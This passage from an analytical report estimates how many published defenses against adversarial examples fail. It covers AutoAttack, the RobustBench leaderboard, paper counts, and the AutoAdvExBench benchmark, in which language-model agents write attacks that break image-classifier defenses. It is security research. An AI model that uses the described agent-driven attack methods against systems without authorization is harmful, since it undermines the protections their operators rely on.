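| 5 to 10 points | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| More than 10 points | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| **Total** | **49** | **9** | **58** |

In the one exception, AutoAttack left 52.84% accuracy, compared with the 52.81% the designers had reported. They had tested it using PGD with 180 random starts of 200 steps each, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

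Of the 58 published figures, 57 were too high, but nearly half of those were too high by no more than 5 points. Twenty of the 58 (34%) were too high by more than 10 points, and ten by more than 30. Of the 35 defenses, 12 (also 34%) had at least one model whose figure was too high by more than 10 points.

Accuracy under attack fell below 2% for six models from five papers. The largest drop was on MNIST, from a claimed 64.25% to zero. Another of the six, the defense by Mustafa and colleagues on RobustML's companion list, fell from 32.32% to 0.28%.

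Some of the comparisons are inexact. A few designers had measured accuracy on only part of the test set. Six of the nine results for models with randomness are for one defense, JEM. Because JEM's paper gave only graphs, Croce and Hein had to estimate its claimed accuracy from other figures. JEM's accuracy fell by 8 to 38 points, so small errors in those estimates would hardly matter.

The study overlaps with the batch tests, since Tramèr and colleagues also attacked k-winners-take-all, ME-Net and the ensemble of networks trained to differ. On ME-Net, AutoAttack did about as well as an attack designed for that defense. With adversarial training, ME-Net kept 26.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 32% under the designed attack. Without it, the figures were 18.2% and 15%. The two teams may not have tested identical models, since they give slightly different figures for ME-Net's claimed accuracy.

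### What RobustBench accepts and records

RobustBench applies AutoAttack to a growing set of models, but only to certain kinds. A model must meet three conditions:

- Its gradients must generally not be zero. This rules out defenses such as thermometer encoding.
- It must give the same output every time it sees the same picture, so defenses that use randomness are out.
- It must not solve an optimization problem for each picture, as Defense-GAN does when it searches for a similar generated digit.

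Croce and colleagues argue that these kinds of defenses often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They make an exception for defenses with a proof. Designers also have to publish a paper describing the method and share the trained model with the RobustBench team, who run AutoAttack themselves.

In late 2020, RobustBench still showed only one robust accuracy for each model. Its FAQ said that "one can estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks", provided that the site restricts which models it accepts. A later version of that answer, in the software documentation by Croce and colleagues, says "mostly without adaptive attacks".

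The table now has one column for accuracy under AutoAttack and another for the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy that any attack has reached. The ranking uses the best known figure, and a short note under the defense's title usually names the attack that produced it. Anyone who finds a stronger attack can submit the result through a form.

Another column is headed "AA eval. potentially unreliable". The software raises this flag if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points (more than 20 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures) after the other three attacks have finished. Those three use the model's gradients, so Square Attack, which doesn't, should find little that they missed. If it finds more, the gradients were probably misleading.

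Some entries have "Unknown" in this column, which does not mean that they passed. They are most likely older entries for which nobody recorded the outcome of the check. All 31 of them on CIFAR-10 are for papers that were public by the end of 2020, and AutoAttack's automatic checks date from September 2021, according to a copy of its release notes on the software index Ecosyste.ms.

### The CIFAR-10 table from 2020 to 2026

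In April 2026 the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 listed 98 defended models from 68 papers and projects. A version from early 2024, which appears in a question Carlini used to test language models, listed 94 models.

| | Late 2020 | Early 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defended models | 45 | 94 | 98 |
| Flagged as potentially unreliable | no such column | 2 | 2 |
| "Unknown" | no such column | 31 | 31 |
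| Checked and not flagged | no such column | 61 | 65 |
| Best known accuracy under 2% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Highest best known accuracy | 65.87% | 71.07% | 73.71% |

The same four models have been at the bottom since 2020. They make up 4% of the models and 6% of the papers and projects. No later entry has scored close to zero, but this is weak evidence that defenses have improved. AutoAttack is free, so designers can run it before they publish, and few would submit a model with such a low score.

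The share under 2% is also a poor measure of how many published claims were false, because the table does not show what designers originally claimed. Adversarial interpolation training, for example, is listed at 36.45%, without the 68.7% its designers had reported. The data files behind the site have a field for the reported figure, so a reader could compare the two there.

Even that comparison would reveal little about newer entries. If the designers measured their robust accuracy with AutoAttack, running it again will give nearly the same number, so only a different attack could refute the claim.

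Nineteen of the 98 models have a lower best known accuracy than ordinary adversarial training, which is listed at 44.04%. Some of these were designed for other aims, such as faster training, a smaller network or a proof. Others were originally reported to do better than adversarial training, including four with reported accuracies of more than 57%, at least 10 points above the 47% first reported for adversarial training.

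#### Removed and missing entries

No model seems to have disappeared from the table between late 2020 and April 2026, though Croce and colleagues do allow for removal. Designers who have run AutoAttack themselves may ask for a temporary entry without sharing their model. The site marks such entries as "unverified", and the team may delete them if the designers never share the model. None of the 98 has that mark. The table has no column for withdrawn defenses, so readers cannot tell from the current version alone whether a model has been deleted.

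Three of the 28 models in Croce and Hein's 2020 study that fit this table were missing from the start, in late 2020, and were still missing in April 2026. Each is the weaker of two models from the same paper. One was trained with the replacement for the cross-entropy loss, and AutoAttack cut its robust accuracy from 31.4% to zero. RobustBench lists only the version with adversarial training, at 43.48%, so the collapsed model would be left out of any count based on the leaderboard.

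### The downgraded entries

In 16 of the 98 rows, the best known accuracy is lower than the AutoAttack accuracy. In 12 of these, the difference is less than 0.4 points and comes from the designers' own tests, which included another attack or a modified AutoAttack. The other four are a stable neural ODE, k-winners-take-all and two models with an addition called MeanSparse. A third MeanSparse model is similarly downgraded in the RobustBench table for CIFAR-100.

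| Entry | Network without the addition | AutoAttack | Best known | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% | Yes |
| MeanSparse on the top-ranked network, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% | No |
| MeanSparse on an older network, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% | No |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% | No |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | not listed | 18.50% | 7.40% | Yes |

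#### Stable neural ODE

This defense adds a block governed by a differential equation to a network that is already robust. The equation is meant to pull slightly disturbed values back to the same stable point, undoing the attacker's changes. Under AutoAttack, the block appeared to add almost 5 points to the network's accuracy.

The lower figure comes from an additional test that attacked the defended model with adversarial examples made on the original network, without the new block. Combined with AutoAttack, these examples cut accuracy to 64.20%, about 2 points below the original network's accuracy under attack. Examples made on another model had also been a warning sign for thermometer encoding and stochastic activation pruning. The block does seem to help with unaltered pictures, where accuracy is 93.73% with it and 92.23% without.

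#### MeanSparse

MeanSparse also modifies a network that has already been through adversarial training. It replaces values inside the network that are close to their average with the average itself. For example, if a value averages 2.0 and MeanSparse flattens anything within 0.3 of that, 2.1 becomes 2.0 and 2.5 stays the same. This is meant to remove an attacker's small changes while keeping the larger differences between pictures.

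Flattening also removes part of the gradient, because a small change to 2.1 no longer has any effect. The models were downgraded after an attack using PGD with BPDA, which works around steps like this. All three ended up slightly less robust than the networks they started from. On ImageNet, Croce and colleagues list a MeanSparse model at 58.92% and the original network at 59.56%.

RobustBench did not flag any of the three CIFAR entries. MeanSparse flattens only some values, so the model still has a usable gradient and meets the first entry condition. Square Attack evidently succeeded on few images that the first three attacks had missed, so it did not trigger the flag. The flag can detect when an attack without gradients does better, but here all four attacks missed the same weakness.

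#### k-winners-take-all

The flag exists because of this defense. The three attacks that use the model's internals worked poorly because its class scores jump, and Square Attack then lowered accuracy by more than another 10 points.

Running Square Attack for longer lowered accuracy further. Croce and Hein got it down to 8.0% on 500 pictures with 10,000 queries and ten random starts. The RobustBench team later used 30 random starts, which gave the 7.40% in the table.

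Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the defense's accuracy to 0.16%, but on a network of a different design. RobustBench mentions that result in a note but does not use it as the best known accuracy, because the listed model may behave differently. The defense therefore has an official score of 7.40%, even though it has almost no robustness against its strongest known attack. In late 2020 the site still showed 18.50% and did not mention a lower figure.

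### The defenses that RobustBench leaves out

One objection to RobustBench is that its entry conditions exclude the defenses most likely to fail. The ICLR 2018 group supports this, since at least five of its seven broken defenses would not qualify (thermometer encoding, input transformations, stochastic activation pruning, random resizing and Defense-GAN), while both defenses that held would. Applying the conditions would lower the group's failure rate from 7 in 9 to at most 2 in 4.

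Croce and Hein's study suggests the same thing. Seven of the nine results for models with randomness (78%) fell by more than 10 points, compared with 13 of the 49 for models without it (27%). However, the nine results come from only three defenses.

Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions could bias the leaderboard. They say they keep them because no standard test works reliably on the excluded kinds of defense, so each would need its own attack. They would rather leave a defense out than publish a figure that is far too high, and they plan to lift the conditions if a reliable test appears. Randomness also complicates the definition of robust accuracy, since a model may label the same picture correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.

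A leaderboard that runs the same attacks on every entry could rank a weak defense too highly. "Ensemble everything everywhere", which uses randomness, had 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. That would have put it 25th in the April 2026 table, ahead of most forms of adversarial training. An attack designed for it reduced its accuracy to 10.9%.

The conditions therefore make sense for a ranking, where one inflated score can mislead everyone who uses it. But they also limit RobustBench's share of failures to defenses that are relatively easy to test. A count of broken defenses has to cover the excluded ones too, which RobustBench does not list.

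### How much a good AutoAttack score is worth

For models that use adversarial training and little else, AutoAttack seems to come very close to the true accuracy under attack. RobustBench lists one CIFAR-10 model with a proof that its accuracy can't fall below 32.24% under any attack within the perturbation budget. AutoAttack lowers its accuracy to 32.64%, so a stronger attack within that budget could lower it by at most another 0.4 points.

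Results from other attacks are consistent with this. In 11 rows of the CIFAR-10 table, the designers combined AutoAttack with an attack called MultiTargeted, which lowered accuracy by at most 0.13 points. On CIFAR-100, a newer attack called MALT lowered the accuracy of two models by 0.01 and 0.06 points. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* tested nearly 50 defended models and reports lower robust accuracy than existing methods on all of them, with about a tenth as many steps. AutoAttack is therefore no longer the strongest or fastest automated test, but on ordinary models a stronger one may not change the results much.

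AutoAttack is less dependable when a defense adds something unusual to a robust network. Under AutoAttack, each of the four additions in the table of downgrades appeared to improve robustness by 1 to 5 points. Under a later attack, all four models were less robust than the networks without the additions. The same had happened with several of the nine test-time defenses.

The highest scores in a ranking by AutoAttack accuracy are more likely than others to be overestimates, because a defense can reach the top either by being very robust or because AutoAttack overestimates its robustness. In early 2024, the stable neural ODE had the highest AutoAttack accuracy in the CIFAR-10 table. In April 2026, one MeanSparse model had the highest on CIFAR-10 and another had the highest on CIFAR-100. Later attacks lowered the measured accuracy of all three. Ranking by best known accuracy reduces the problem,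 but only after someone has found a better attack.

If AutoAttack stays within the stated perturbation limit and leaves far less accuracy than the designers claimed, their claim is false. But a good score rules out only the weaknesses that AutoAttack's four attacks can find, which is why Tramèr and colleagues insisted that each defense needs an attack designed for it.

For 82 of the 98 models, the best known accuracy is the AutoAttack accuracy. Other attackers may have tried and failed to lower it, or nobody may have tried. RobustBench records only successful attempts, so readers can't tell from its table which happened.

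## How much of the literature has been checked

RobustBench's main table covers 68 papers and projects, and attackers have designed attacks for the defenses in about 50 papers. Nobody seems to have counted how many defenses researchers have published, so it is unclear what share of the literature has been checked. The closest substitutes for a count are two lists of papers about adversarial examples and a search that Carlini and colleagues ran to collect defenses for *AutoAdvExBench*.

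### Lists of every paper on adversarial examples

For years Carlini kept a list of all the papers about adversarial examples on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. In a reading list last updated in November 2019, Carlini (2018) called the arXiv list unfiltered and said it had "1000+" papers. It had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, according to *New pages*, an announcement by the Waseda University group that continues the list.

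Carlini's list has a broad rule for inclusion. Lorenz (2024), who modelled a similar list on it and uses the same rule, includes any paper that focuses on adversarial examples or uses them extensively, though he says he can't guarantee he has found every one. Under this rule, a new attack, a survey, a theorem and a defense each count as one entry, as does Carlini and Wagner's paper on ten broken detectors.

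The Waseda group replaced Carlini's judgement with a text classifier trained on his list. The classifier weights each word in a paper more heavily if it is frequent in that paper and rare in others, then converts the weights into a score between 0% and 100%. The group's list shows every paper that scores at least 40%. By 1 September 2026 the group had added 2,806 papers submitted since mid-September 2025, bringing the total across the two lists to 16,503.

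In a test on papers held back from training, the classifier had an AUC of 0.998, so it almost always scored a paper from Carlini's list above an unrelated one. The AUC doesn't measure how many unrelated papers pass the 40% mark. Unrelated papers far outnumber relevant ones, so even a small error rate matters. If the classifier wrongly accepted 1% of 100,000 unrelated papers, it would add 1,000 of them to the list.

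The entries for August 2026 cover a wide range of subjects, including attacks on robots, poisoned training data, hidden instructions aimed at language models, and SQL injection, a way of attacking the databases behind websites. Few of them concern a classifier that mislabels a slightly altered picture. Dividing the 52 broken defenses counted earlier by 16,503 papers gives 0.3%, but that figure means little because the papers include attacks and other subjects as well as defenses.

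### From 612,495 papers to 46

Carlini and colleagues searched specifically for defenses, and wanted as many as possible in working order to test whether language models can break them. Their search is the best available evidence on the size of the literature, though they did not design it as a census.

| Stage | What remained | How they filtered | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 612,495 papers | Almost all arXiv papers from ten years, by their description | |
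| Topic | Just over 10,000 papers | A simple word-based classifier | Papers on other subjects |
| Possible defenses | 1,652 papers | The language model GPT-4o, shown a few examples | Attacks, theory and other work on adversarial examples |
| Distinct defenses with code | 211 papers | A check for links to code, then manual selection | Papers without code, papers that were not defenses, close variants |
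| Working code | 46 papers | An attempt to run each one | Code that would not run after a few hours' work |
| Final set | 51 implementations | A count of separate versions | |

The count of 1,652 includes some papers that are not defenses, because Carlini and colleagues told GPT-4o to err on the side of inclusion and accepted a fairly high rate of false positives. It also omits some defenses. The search covered only arXiv and ended before the past year and a half of papers appeared, and the two automatic filters may have missed some papers that were on arXiv.

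About 16% of the papers on adversarial examples passed the GPT-4o filter (1,652 of roughly 10,200). If the same share held for the 16,503 papers on the Carlini and Waseda lists, there would be about 2,600 possible defenses by September 2026. The Waseda list has grown by about 240 papers a month, which would add around 40 possible defenses each month. Both estimates are rough because recent entries are more often about language models than older ones.

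Carlini and colleagues went from 1,652 papers to 211 by excluding those that had no code, were not really defenses, or resembled a defense already in the set. They don't give separate numbers for these reasons, so readers can't tell from their search how many true defenses lack public code.

Removing close variants affects adversarial training most. Dozens of papers propose versions that train the model differently but that an attacker would test in the same way, and Carlini and colleagues kept only one or a few of them. The figure of 211 is therefore closer to a count of different ideas than of papers, and it underrepresents adversarial training, the family of defenses that has held up best.

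#### Why most of the code would not run

Carlini and colleagues excluded 165 (78%) of the 211 papers because they could not get the code to work. Most of the failures came from outdated software libraries or missing instructions for training the model or installing required programs. They cite, for example, code written for version 0.11 of TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks. They say they are not claiming that these papers contain mistakes.

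These 165 papers can't count as failures, because a defense that won't run may still be sound, but they are also hard to test. The problem probably gets worse with age, as libraries change and the people who wrote the code move on. Only eight of the 46 remaining entries date from 2018 or earlier, although it is unclear from the search how many of the 211 were that old.

#### Forty-six papers, or 44

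The published list of 46 papers contains two duplicates, so it covers 44 different papers. A nearest-neighbour defense by Sitawarin and Wagner and a paper on label smoothing by Fu and colleagues each appear twice under the same title. The duplicates hardly affect the benchmark, but they show how easily even people who know the field well can miscount defenses.

The 51 implementations are a less accurate count of defenses, because they include all three releases of Sabre, three versions of Mixup Inference and seven entries from one code collection. Carlini and colleagues included some defenses twice because outsiders had written their own versions, and some papers propose more than one method.

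Attackers had already broken the defenses in at least ten of the 44 papers, including defensive distillation, thermometer encoding, k-winners-take-all, Sabre and "Ensemble everything everywhere". So the benchmark adds at most 34 papers to those outsiders had already examined.

### Submissions to the main conferences

Conference submissions provide another estimate of the number of defenses. In February 2020 Carlini estimated that the most recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences had each received 50 to 100 defense submissions, or 150 to 300 in total. Many of these papers are presumably on arXiv too, and a paper that one conference rejects can be submitted to the next, so the total can't simply be added to the 1,652 or multiplied by the number of years.

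Testing every submission from one round would take three to six times as many tailored attacks as the roughly 50 papers have received since 2017.

Peer review should do some of this checking, but Carlini blamed a shortage of qualified reviewers for letting broken defenses through. With so many submissions, a few are likely to reach reviewers who don't know how to evaluate a defense. Suppose a conference receives 75 defenses and each has a 2% chance of getting no expert reviewer. The chance that at least one gets no expert reviewer is 1 − 0.98⁷⁵, or about 78%. The 2% is invented, but the result shows why Carlini could expect a few bad papers to get in by luck even if most reviewers did their job.

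Carlini also thought that designers had little reason to attack their own work seriously. Someone who spends six months on a defense and then breaks it has a negative result, which conferences tend not to accept. He argued that a strong attack takes time to develop and that nobody required one, but he did not accuse anyone of bad faith.

Reviewers' tastes may also affect which claims get published. According to Carlini, papers that claimed robustness only against restricted attackers were never accepted, and the easiest way to get accepted was to claim high accuracy under every threat model. If he is right, accepted papers make sweeping claims more often than submissions do, and sweeping claims are easier to refute. Results from conference papers might then overstate how often defenses in the wider literature fail. However, Carlini also wrote that many arXiv defenses have obvious flaws and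 never get accepted.

### The share under different denominators

The share of defenses that have been checked depends on which defenses are counted and on what "checked" means. In the weakest sense, someone has only run the defense's code. In a stronger sense, someone has tested it with AutoAttack, and in the strongest, someone has designed an attack specifically for it.

For tailored attacks, the numerator is 51 papers, counting the 49 that proposed the 52 broken defenses and the two ICLR 2018 papers whose claims held. The narrower figure of 30 is rounded down from the "over thirty" breaks in the *AutoAdvExBench* footnote.

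| What outsiders did | Number | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the defense, according to the footnote | 30 defenses | 1,652 possible defenses | 1.8% |
| Designed an attack for it | 51 papers | 1,652 possible defenses | 3.1% |
| Designed an attack for it | 51 papers | 826, if half of the candidates are not defenses | 6.2% |
| Designed an attack for it | 51 papers | About 2,600, the estimate for September 2026 | 2.0% |
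| Got the code to run | 46 papers | 211 distinct defenses with code | 21.8% |
| Got the code to run | 46 papers | 1,652 possible defenses | 2.8% |
| Tested it in any of four collections | At most 198 papers | 1,652 possible defenses | 12.0% |

The last row is deliberately generous. It adds the 51 papers to the 35 defenses in Croce and Hein's AutoAttack study, the 68 papers and projects in RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 table, and the 44 different papers in *AutoAdvExBench*:

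51 + 35 + 68 + 44 = 198, and 198 / 1,652 = 12.0%.

The true number is lower because the groups overlap. K-winners-take-all, for instance, is in all four. Some of the tests were also weak, especially those in which a language model tried and failed to break the defense.

If only half of the 1,652 candidates are real defenses, the generous figure doubles to 24%. Counting attacks outside these four collections, including those in RobustBench's other tables, attacks on single defenses and unpublished breaks, would also raise the share by an unknown amount. Still, the share that has faced a tailored attack is probably in the single digits. It could reach 10% only if attackers had tested over 100 more of the 1,652 papers, or if about two-thirds of the candidates were not defenses.

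The 21.8% is the share of selected papers whose code worked. It does not measure whether the defenses worked.

### Could AI agents close the gap?

Attacking a defense takes people a long time, so Carlini and colleagues built *AutoAdvExBench* to measure whether language models can do it without human help. They gave each model tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and ran it as an agent that chose each action after seeing the result of the last one.

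For each defense, the agent had to alter 1,000 images while staying within the dataset's usual perturbation limit. The attack succeeded if accuracy on the altered images was less than half the accuracy on the originals. Accuracy on the unaltered images averages 85.8%.

Asking a model for the attack code in one go never worked, even with eight attempts per defense. When models could run their code and fix errors up to 30 times, they broke three defenses between them. Carlini and colleagues then split the job into four tasks. The table gives the results for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did best on the research code in the March 2025 paper.

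| Task | Completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model on a picture and get class scores | 31 |
| Make the computation differentiable, so that it has a gradient | 22 |
| Take one step in the direction of the gradient and fool the model | 13 |
| Repeat the steps, as in PGD, until accuracy is below half | 11 |

The agent broke 11 of the 51 implementations (21.6%). Half of its 40 failures came at the first task, before any attack had begun. Many defenses alter the image in complicated ways using ordinary program code, and the agent could not convert that code into a form an attack can use. In later stages, it never found the right fix for obfuscated gradients.

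Old software hindered the agents as much as it hindered the people who assembled the benchmark. Sixteen of the implementations use TensorFlow 1, and no agent broke any of them. The agents kept calling functions that do not exist in that version.

Agents did much better on tidier code. The benchmark also has 24 exercise defenses from an online course, which are real defenses rewritten to be easy to analyse. An agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of these (75%), while one using Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 (54%). The newer model did better on research code, so results on the exercises did not predict results there.

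#### Inconsistent totals

The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on research code don't agree. The main results and the discussion give 6 of 51 (12%), while a graph caption gives 9 of 51 (18%). The abstract and the later conference version both give 13%, so the lower count is probably more accurate.

The same paper credits its "strongest agent" with 14 successful attacks, although its best single agent had 11. In the detailed results, 14 is the number of implementations that at least one agent broke. Those 14 implementations cover 11 different defenses, because they include three versions of Mixup Inference and two releases of Sabre. Human attackers had already broken at least three of these defenses: Mixup Inference, Sabre and k-winners-take-all.

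Carlini and colleagues also warn that a successful attack on their copy of a defense is not a definitive break, because the copy may differ from the original. For example, their copy of the honeypot defense may not behave as its designers intended, since it labels only 37.7% of unaltered pictures correctly, a figure that no agent lowered.

An agent's failure to break a defense is even weaker evidence that the defense is robust. The best agent lowered the accuracy of "Ensemble everything everywhere" only from 85.2% on clean inputs to 83.7%, but an attack that Zhang and colleagues designed by hand lowered it to 10.9%.

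#### Later models

Carlini and colleagues report better results in the conference version of July 2025. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real implementations, and a combination of agents broke 37%, or about 15 and 19 implementations if the set still had 51. The combination also broke 87% of the exercises, so there was still a wide gap in success rates between exercises and the code that researchers write for their own papers.

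As of October 2026, there seem to be no published results on this benchmark for models released in 2026. In March 2026, its public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, listed only agents built on GPT-4o, o1 and versions of Claude Sonnet. In a related field, *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that devised attacks on language models and outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The 2025 scores are therefore a poor guide to what current models could do against image defenses.

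#### What a better agent would still need

Cost is unlikely to be what limits how many defenses get checked. The 2025 agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense and took 24 to 56 hours to run on all 75 defenses, using a machine with one graphics processor. At those rates, attacking 1,652 defenses would cost roughly $840 to $6,200 and take three to seven weeks on the same machine.

Access to working code is the harder problem. *AutoAdvExBench* contains only defenses that people had already run. An agent that beat all of them would have tested only 46 papers, or 2.8% of the 1,652. If it could also repair the old code for 165 other papers, it would reach 211, or 12.8%. The rest lack code, duplicate an idea already in the set or are not defenses.

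For a defense without code, the agent would have to build its own copy from the paper. People have made serious mistakes at this step, as they did with stochastic activation pruning, and an agent working through hundreds of papers could make many before anyone noticed. The attack is easier to verify, because the separate check that Zhang and colleagues recommend would show whether it worked on the copy, and nobody would have to follow the agent's reasoning. To confirm that the copy matches the published defense, someone would have to ask its designers, which would take a great deal of correspondence for several hundred defenses.

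## What failure rate the counts support

Attackers have designed attacks for the defenses in only about 51 papers, so we would have to infer a failure rate for the whole field from those papers. That would be easy if the 51 were a random sample.

### If each study were a random sample

Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, showed how to calculate limits on a population's true rate from a count in a random sample. Their 95% interval excludes rates that would make a count as extreme as the observed one too unlikely. The lower limit is the rate at which a count at least as high as the observed one has a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit is the rate at which a count at least as low has that same chance.

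Take the 7 broken defenses out of 9 at ICLR 2018. If the true failure rate were 40%, the chance of seeing 7, 8 or 9 failures would be

36 × 0.4⁷ × 0.6² + 9 × 0.4⁸ × 0.6 + 0.4⁹ ≈ 0.025,

so the lower limit is 40%. The same reasoning from the other side gives an upper limit of 97%.

The lower limit is easier to calculate when every defense fails. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n failures in n tests is pⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.025 gives a lower limit of 0.025^(1/n), which is about 75% for the thirteen conference defenses.

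| Study | Broken | 95% interval if the sample were random |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2018 | 7 of 9 | 40% to 97% |
| Detectors, 2017 | 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| Conference defenses, 2020 | 13 of 13 | 75% to 100% |
| Test-time defenses, 2022 | 9 of 9 | 66% to 100% |
| Graph defenses, 2023 | 7 of 7 | 59% to 100% |

*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) explains that these "exact" intervals are wider than approximate ones but contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. The approximation in most textbooks does badly with samples this small. It gives an interval of 51% to 105% for 7 of 9, and 100% to 100% for 13 of 13.

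The nine ICLR defenses were all the non-certified white-box defenses at that conference, not a sample, so the failure rate for that group was 78%. The interval of 40% to 97% applies only if you treat them as a random sample from a larger group, such as all defenses of that period.

### Why the intervals mislead when attackers choose

The intervals account for random sampling error but not for attackers preferring some defenses over others. If attackers are k times as likely to pick a flawed defense as a sound one, the odds of a flaw (flawed defenses divided by sound ones) are k times as high among their targets as in the field.

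For the thirteen conference defenses, the lower limit of 75.3% corresponds to odds of 0.753/0.247, or about 3.05. If k is 5, the odds in the field could be as low as 3.05/5 = 0.61, which is a failure rate of 38%. If k is 10, the limit falls to 23%. Nobody knows what k was, and it could have been below 1, since Tramèr and colleagues picked at least one defense because its designers had tested it thoroughly. If k is 0.5, the limit rises to 86%.

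The six batch tests, counting the two conferences and the four studies with chosen targets, cover 50 defenses, of which 48 broke. That is 96%, with an exact interval of 86% to 99.5%. Pooling the studies narrows the interval because a larger sample reduces error from chance, but it doesn't reduce any bias from a preference for flawed targets. The narrower interval also makes a biased figure look more trustworthy.

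The calculation also assumes that each defense is an independent trial, but many are not. The ten detectors came from seven papers, and counting papers instead of detectors lowers their limit from 69% to 59%. Athalye and colleagues call the intuition behind Defense-GAN "nearly identical" to the one behind PixelDefend, so understanding one would help an attacker break the other. Carlini also helped test 34 of the 50 defenses.

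Finally, the pooled 96% has no single meaning. It counts a test-time defense that lost 5 points the same as an image defense that lost everything, and it combines defenses for photographs, speech and citation graphs.

### Limits that assume nothing about untested defenses

Another approach is to assume nothing about the untested defenses and calculate how much they could change the failure rate. Suppose that, out of N defenses, attackers have broken b and tested s others that held, so N − b − s are untested. If x of the untested ones would fail, the failure rate is (b + x)/N.

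The lowest possible value of x is zero, which gives b/N. The highest is N − b − s, and then the rate is (N − s)/N. So

b/N ≤ failure rate ≤ 1 − s/N.

The gap between the two limits is the untested share of the group.

Economists call this partial identification. Manski and Molinari (2020) used it in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, when few people had been able to get tested and most of those who could were already ill. By 6 April 2020, only about 0.5% of people in Illinois had been tested. Without assumptions about everyone else, the possible infection rates there spanned more than 99.5 percentage points.

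The literature on defenses is in nearly the same position. Carlini and colleagues found 1,652 possible defenses in their search, and the comparison here assumes that these include all 51 papers with tailored attacks. Attackers broke the defenses in 49 of those 51 papers, and the defenses in the other 2 held.

- Lower limit: 49/1,652 = 3.0%
- Upper limit: 1 − 2/1,652 = 99.9%

The counts rule out only that almost no defenses fail or that all of them do. If only half of the candidates are really defenses, the range is 5.9% to 99.8%. Counting all 68 papers and projects in RobustBench's main table as having held would be far too generous, and even that would lower the upper limit only to about 96%.

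The same formula is much more useful for ICLR 2018. Of 12 defense papers, 7 were broken, 2 held and 3 were untested, so the failure rate lies between 7/12 (58%) and 10/12 (83%). Athalye and colleagues counted 13 papers in their talk, which gives a range of 54% to 85%. Two of the untested papers had proofs. If the proofs are correct, those papers count as defenses that held, and the range for 12 papers narrows to between 58% and 67%.

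These upper limits assume that the defenses that held were sound. Manski and Molinari faced the same problem with medical tests. They trusted positive results but assumed that 10% to 40% of people with negative results had been infected. Similarly, a successful attack shows that a defense is broken, but a failed attack doesn't show that it is sound. A defense without a proof could still be broken, so strictly the upper limit would go back up. This worry is small for the ICLR group because adversarial training has survived so many attacks since 2018.

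#### What one more assumption would do

Manski and Molinari narrowed their range by assuming that untested people were infected no more often than tested people, which was plausible because doctors mostly tested people with symptoms. Since most tests had come back negative, this assumption helped lower the highest possible infection rate in Illinois to 52%.

The equivalent assumption here is that untested defenses fail no more often than tested ones. This seems reasonable if attackers target defenses that look weak. But 49 of the 51 tested papers failed, so the assumption only lowers the upper limit on the failure rate from 99.9% to 96%.

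The opposite assumption, that untested defenses fail at least as often as tested ones, has a far bigger effect. It puts the failure rate for all 1,652 between 96% and 99.9%. One reason to make it is that most tested defenses had passed peer review, while Carlini has written that many defenses on arXiv have obvious flaws and never get accepted. Anyone who says that nearly all defenses fail is relying on something like this assumption, stated or not. The counts alone can't show which assumption is right, but the many untested variants of adversarial training are a good reason to doubt this one.

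#### A random sample would be cheap by comparison

To narrow the range to 20 points with no assumptions at all, outsiders would have to test 80% of the candidates, or 1,322 papers. A random sample could do it with far fewer. According to Thulin, the expected width of an exact 95% interval is roughly

2 × 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) + 1/n.

If the true failure rate is near 80%, a sample of 72 defenses gives a 95% confidence interval about 20 points wide (0.185 plus a continuity correction of 0.014). Attackers have already designed attacks for 51 papers, so a sample of 72 is not unrealistic.

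Old code would again be the obstacle. If only 22% of the defenses ran, as in Carlini and colleagues' search, about 16 of the 72 would work and the other 56 would count as untested, so 78 percentage points of uncertainty about the failure rate would return. Whoever did the survey would first have to repair or rebuild most of the defenses.

### The same nine papers counted five ways

Even when every defense in a group has been tested, the failure rate depends on what counts as one defense. Athalye and colleagues counted each ICLR paper as one. But the paper on input transformations covers five transformations, including JPEG compression and cropping, and the attackers could bypass each separately, so it could count as five. Other papers share an idea and could be counted together as one.

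| What counts as one defense | Broken | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each technique, with the five transformations separate | 11 of 13 | 85% |
| Each family of designs | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| Each paper | 7 of 9 | 78% |
| Each of the three types of obfuscated gradients, plus adversarial training | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Hiding the gradient, or adversarial training | 1 of 2 | 50% |

The six families in the second row are adversarial training (two papers), rebuilding the picture with a generative model (PixelDefend and Defense-GAN), transforming the input (two papers), thermometer encoding, stochastic activation pruning and the LID detector. Someone else might group the defenses differently, and with so few of them, each choice changes the result.

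All of these rates are correct, but they suit different purposes. A reviewer assessing a new paper wants the rate by paper. Someone deciding which line of research to fund might prefer the rate by family, since they would learn little from a tenth paper on a failed idea. The last row is too coarse for either purpose, though it describes the result of the 2018 study better than any of the percentages.

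### Why leaderboard entries seem to survive

Attackers broke 48 of the 50 defenses in the batch tests. In RobustBench's main table, only 4 of 98 models have a best known robust accuracy under 2%, and most keep a substantial share of their accuracy under attack. Both results are sound, and they conflict much less than they seem to.

Much of the difference comes from which defenses are in each group. Most leaderboard entries use adversarial training or a variant of it, while most of the batch tests left it out. At ICLR 2018, adversarial training failed in 0 of 2 papers, and other defenses failed in 7 of 7. At those rates, a leaderboard where nine in ten entries used adversarial training would have a failure rate of 10%.

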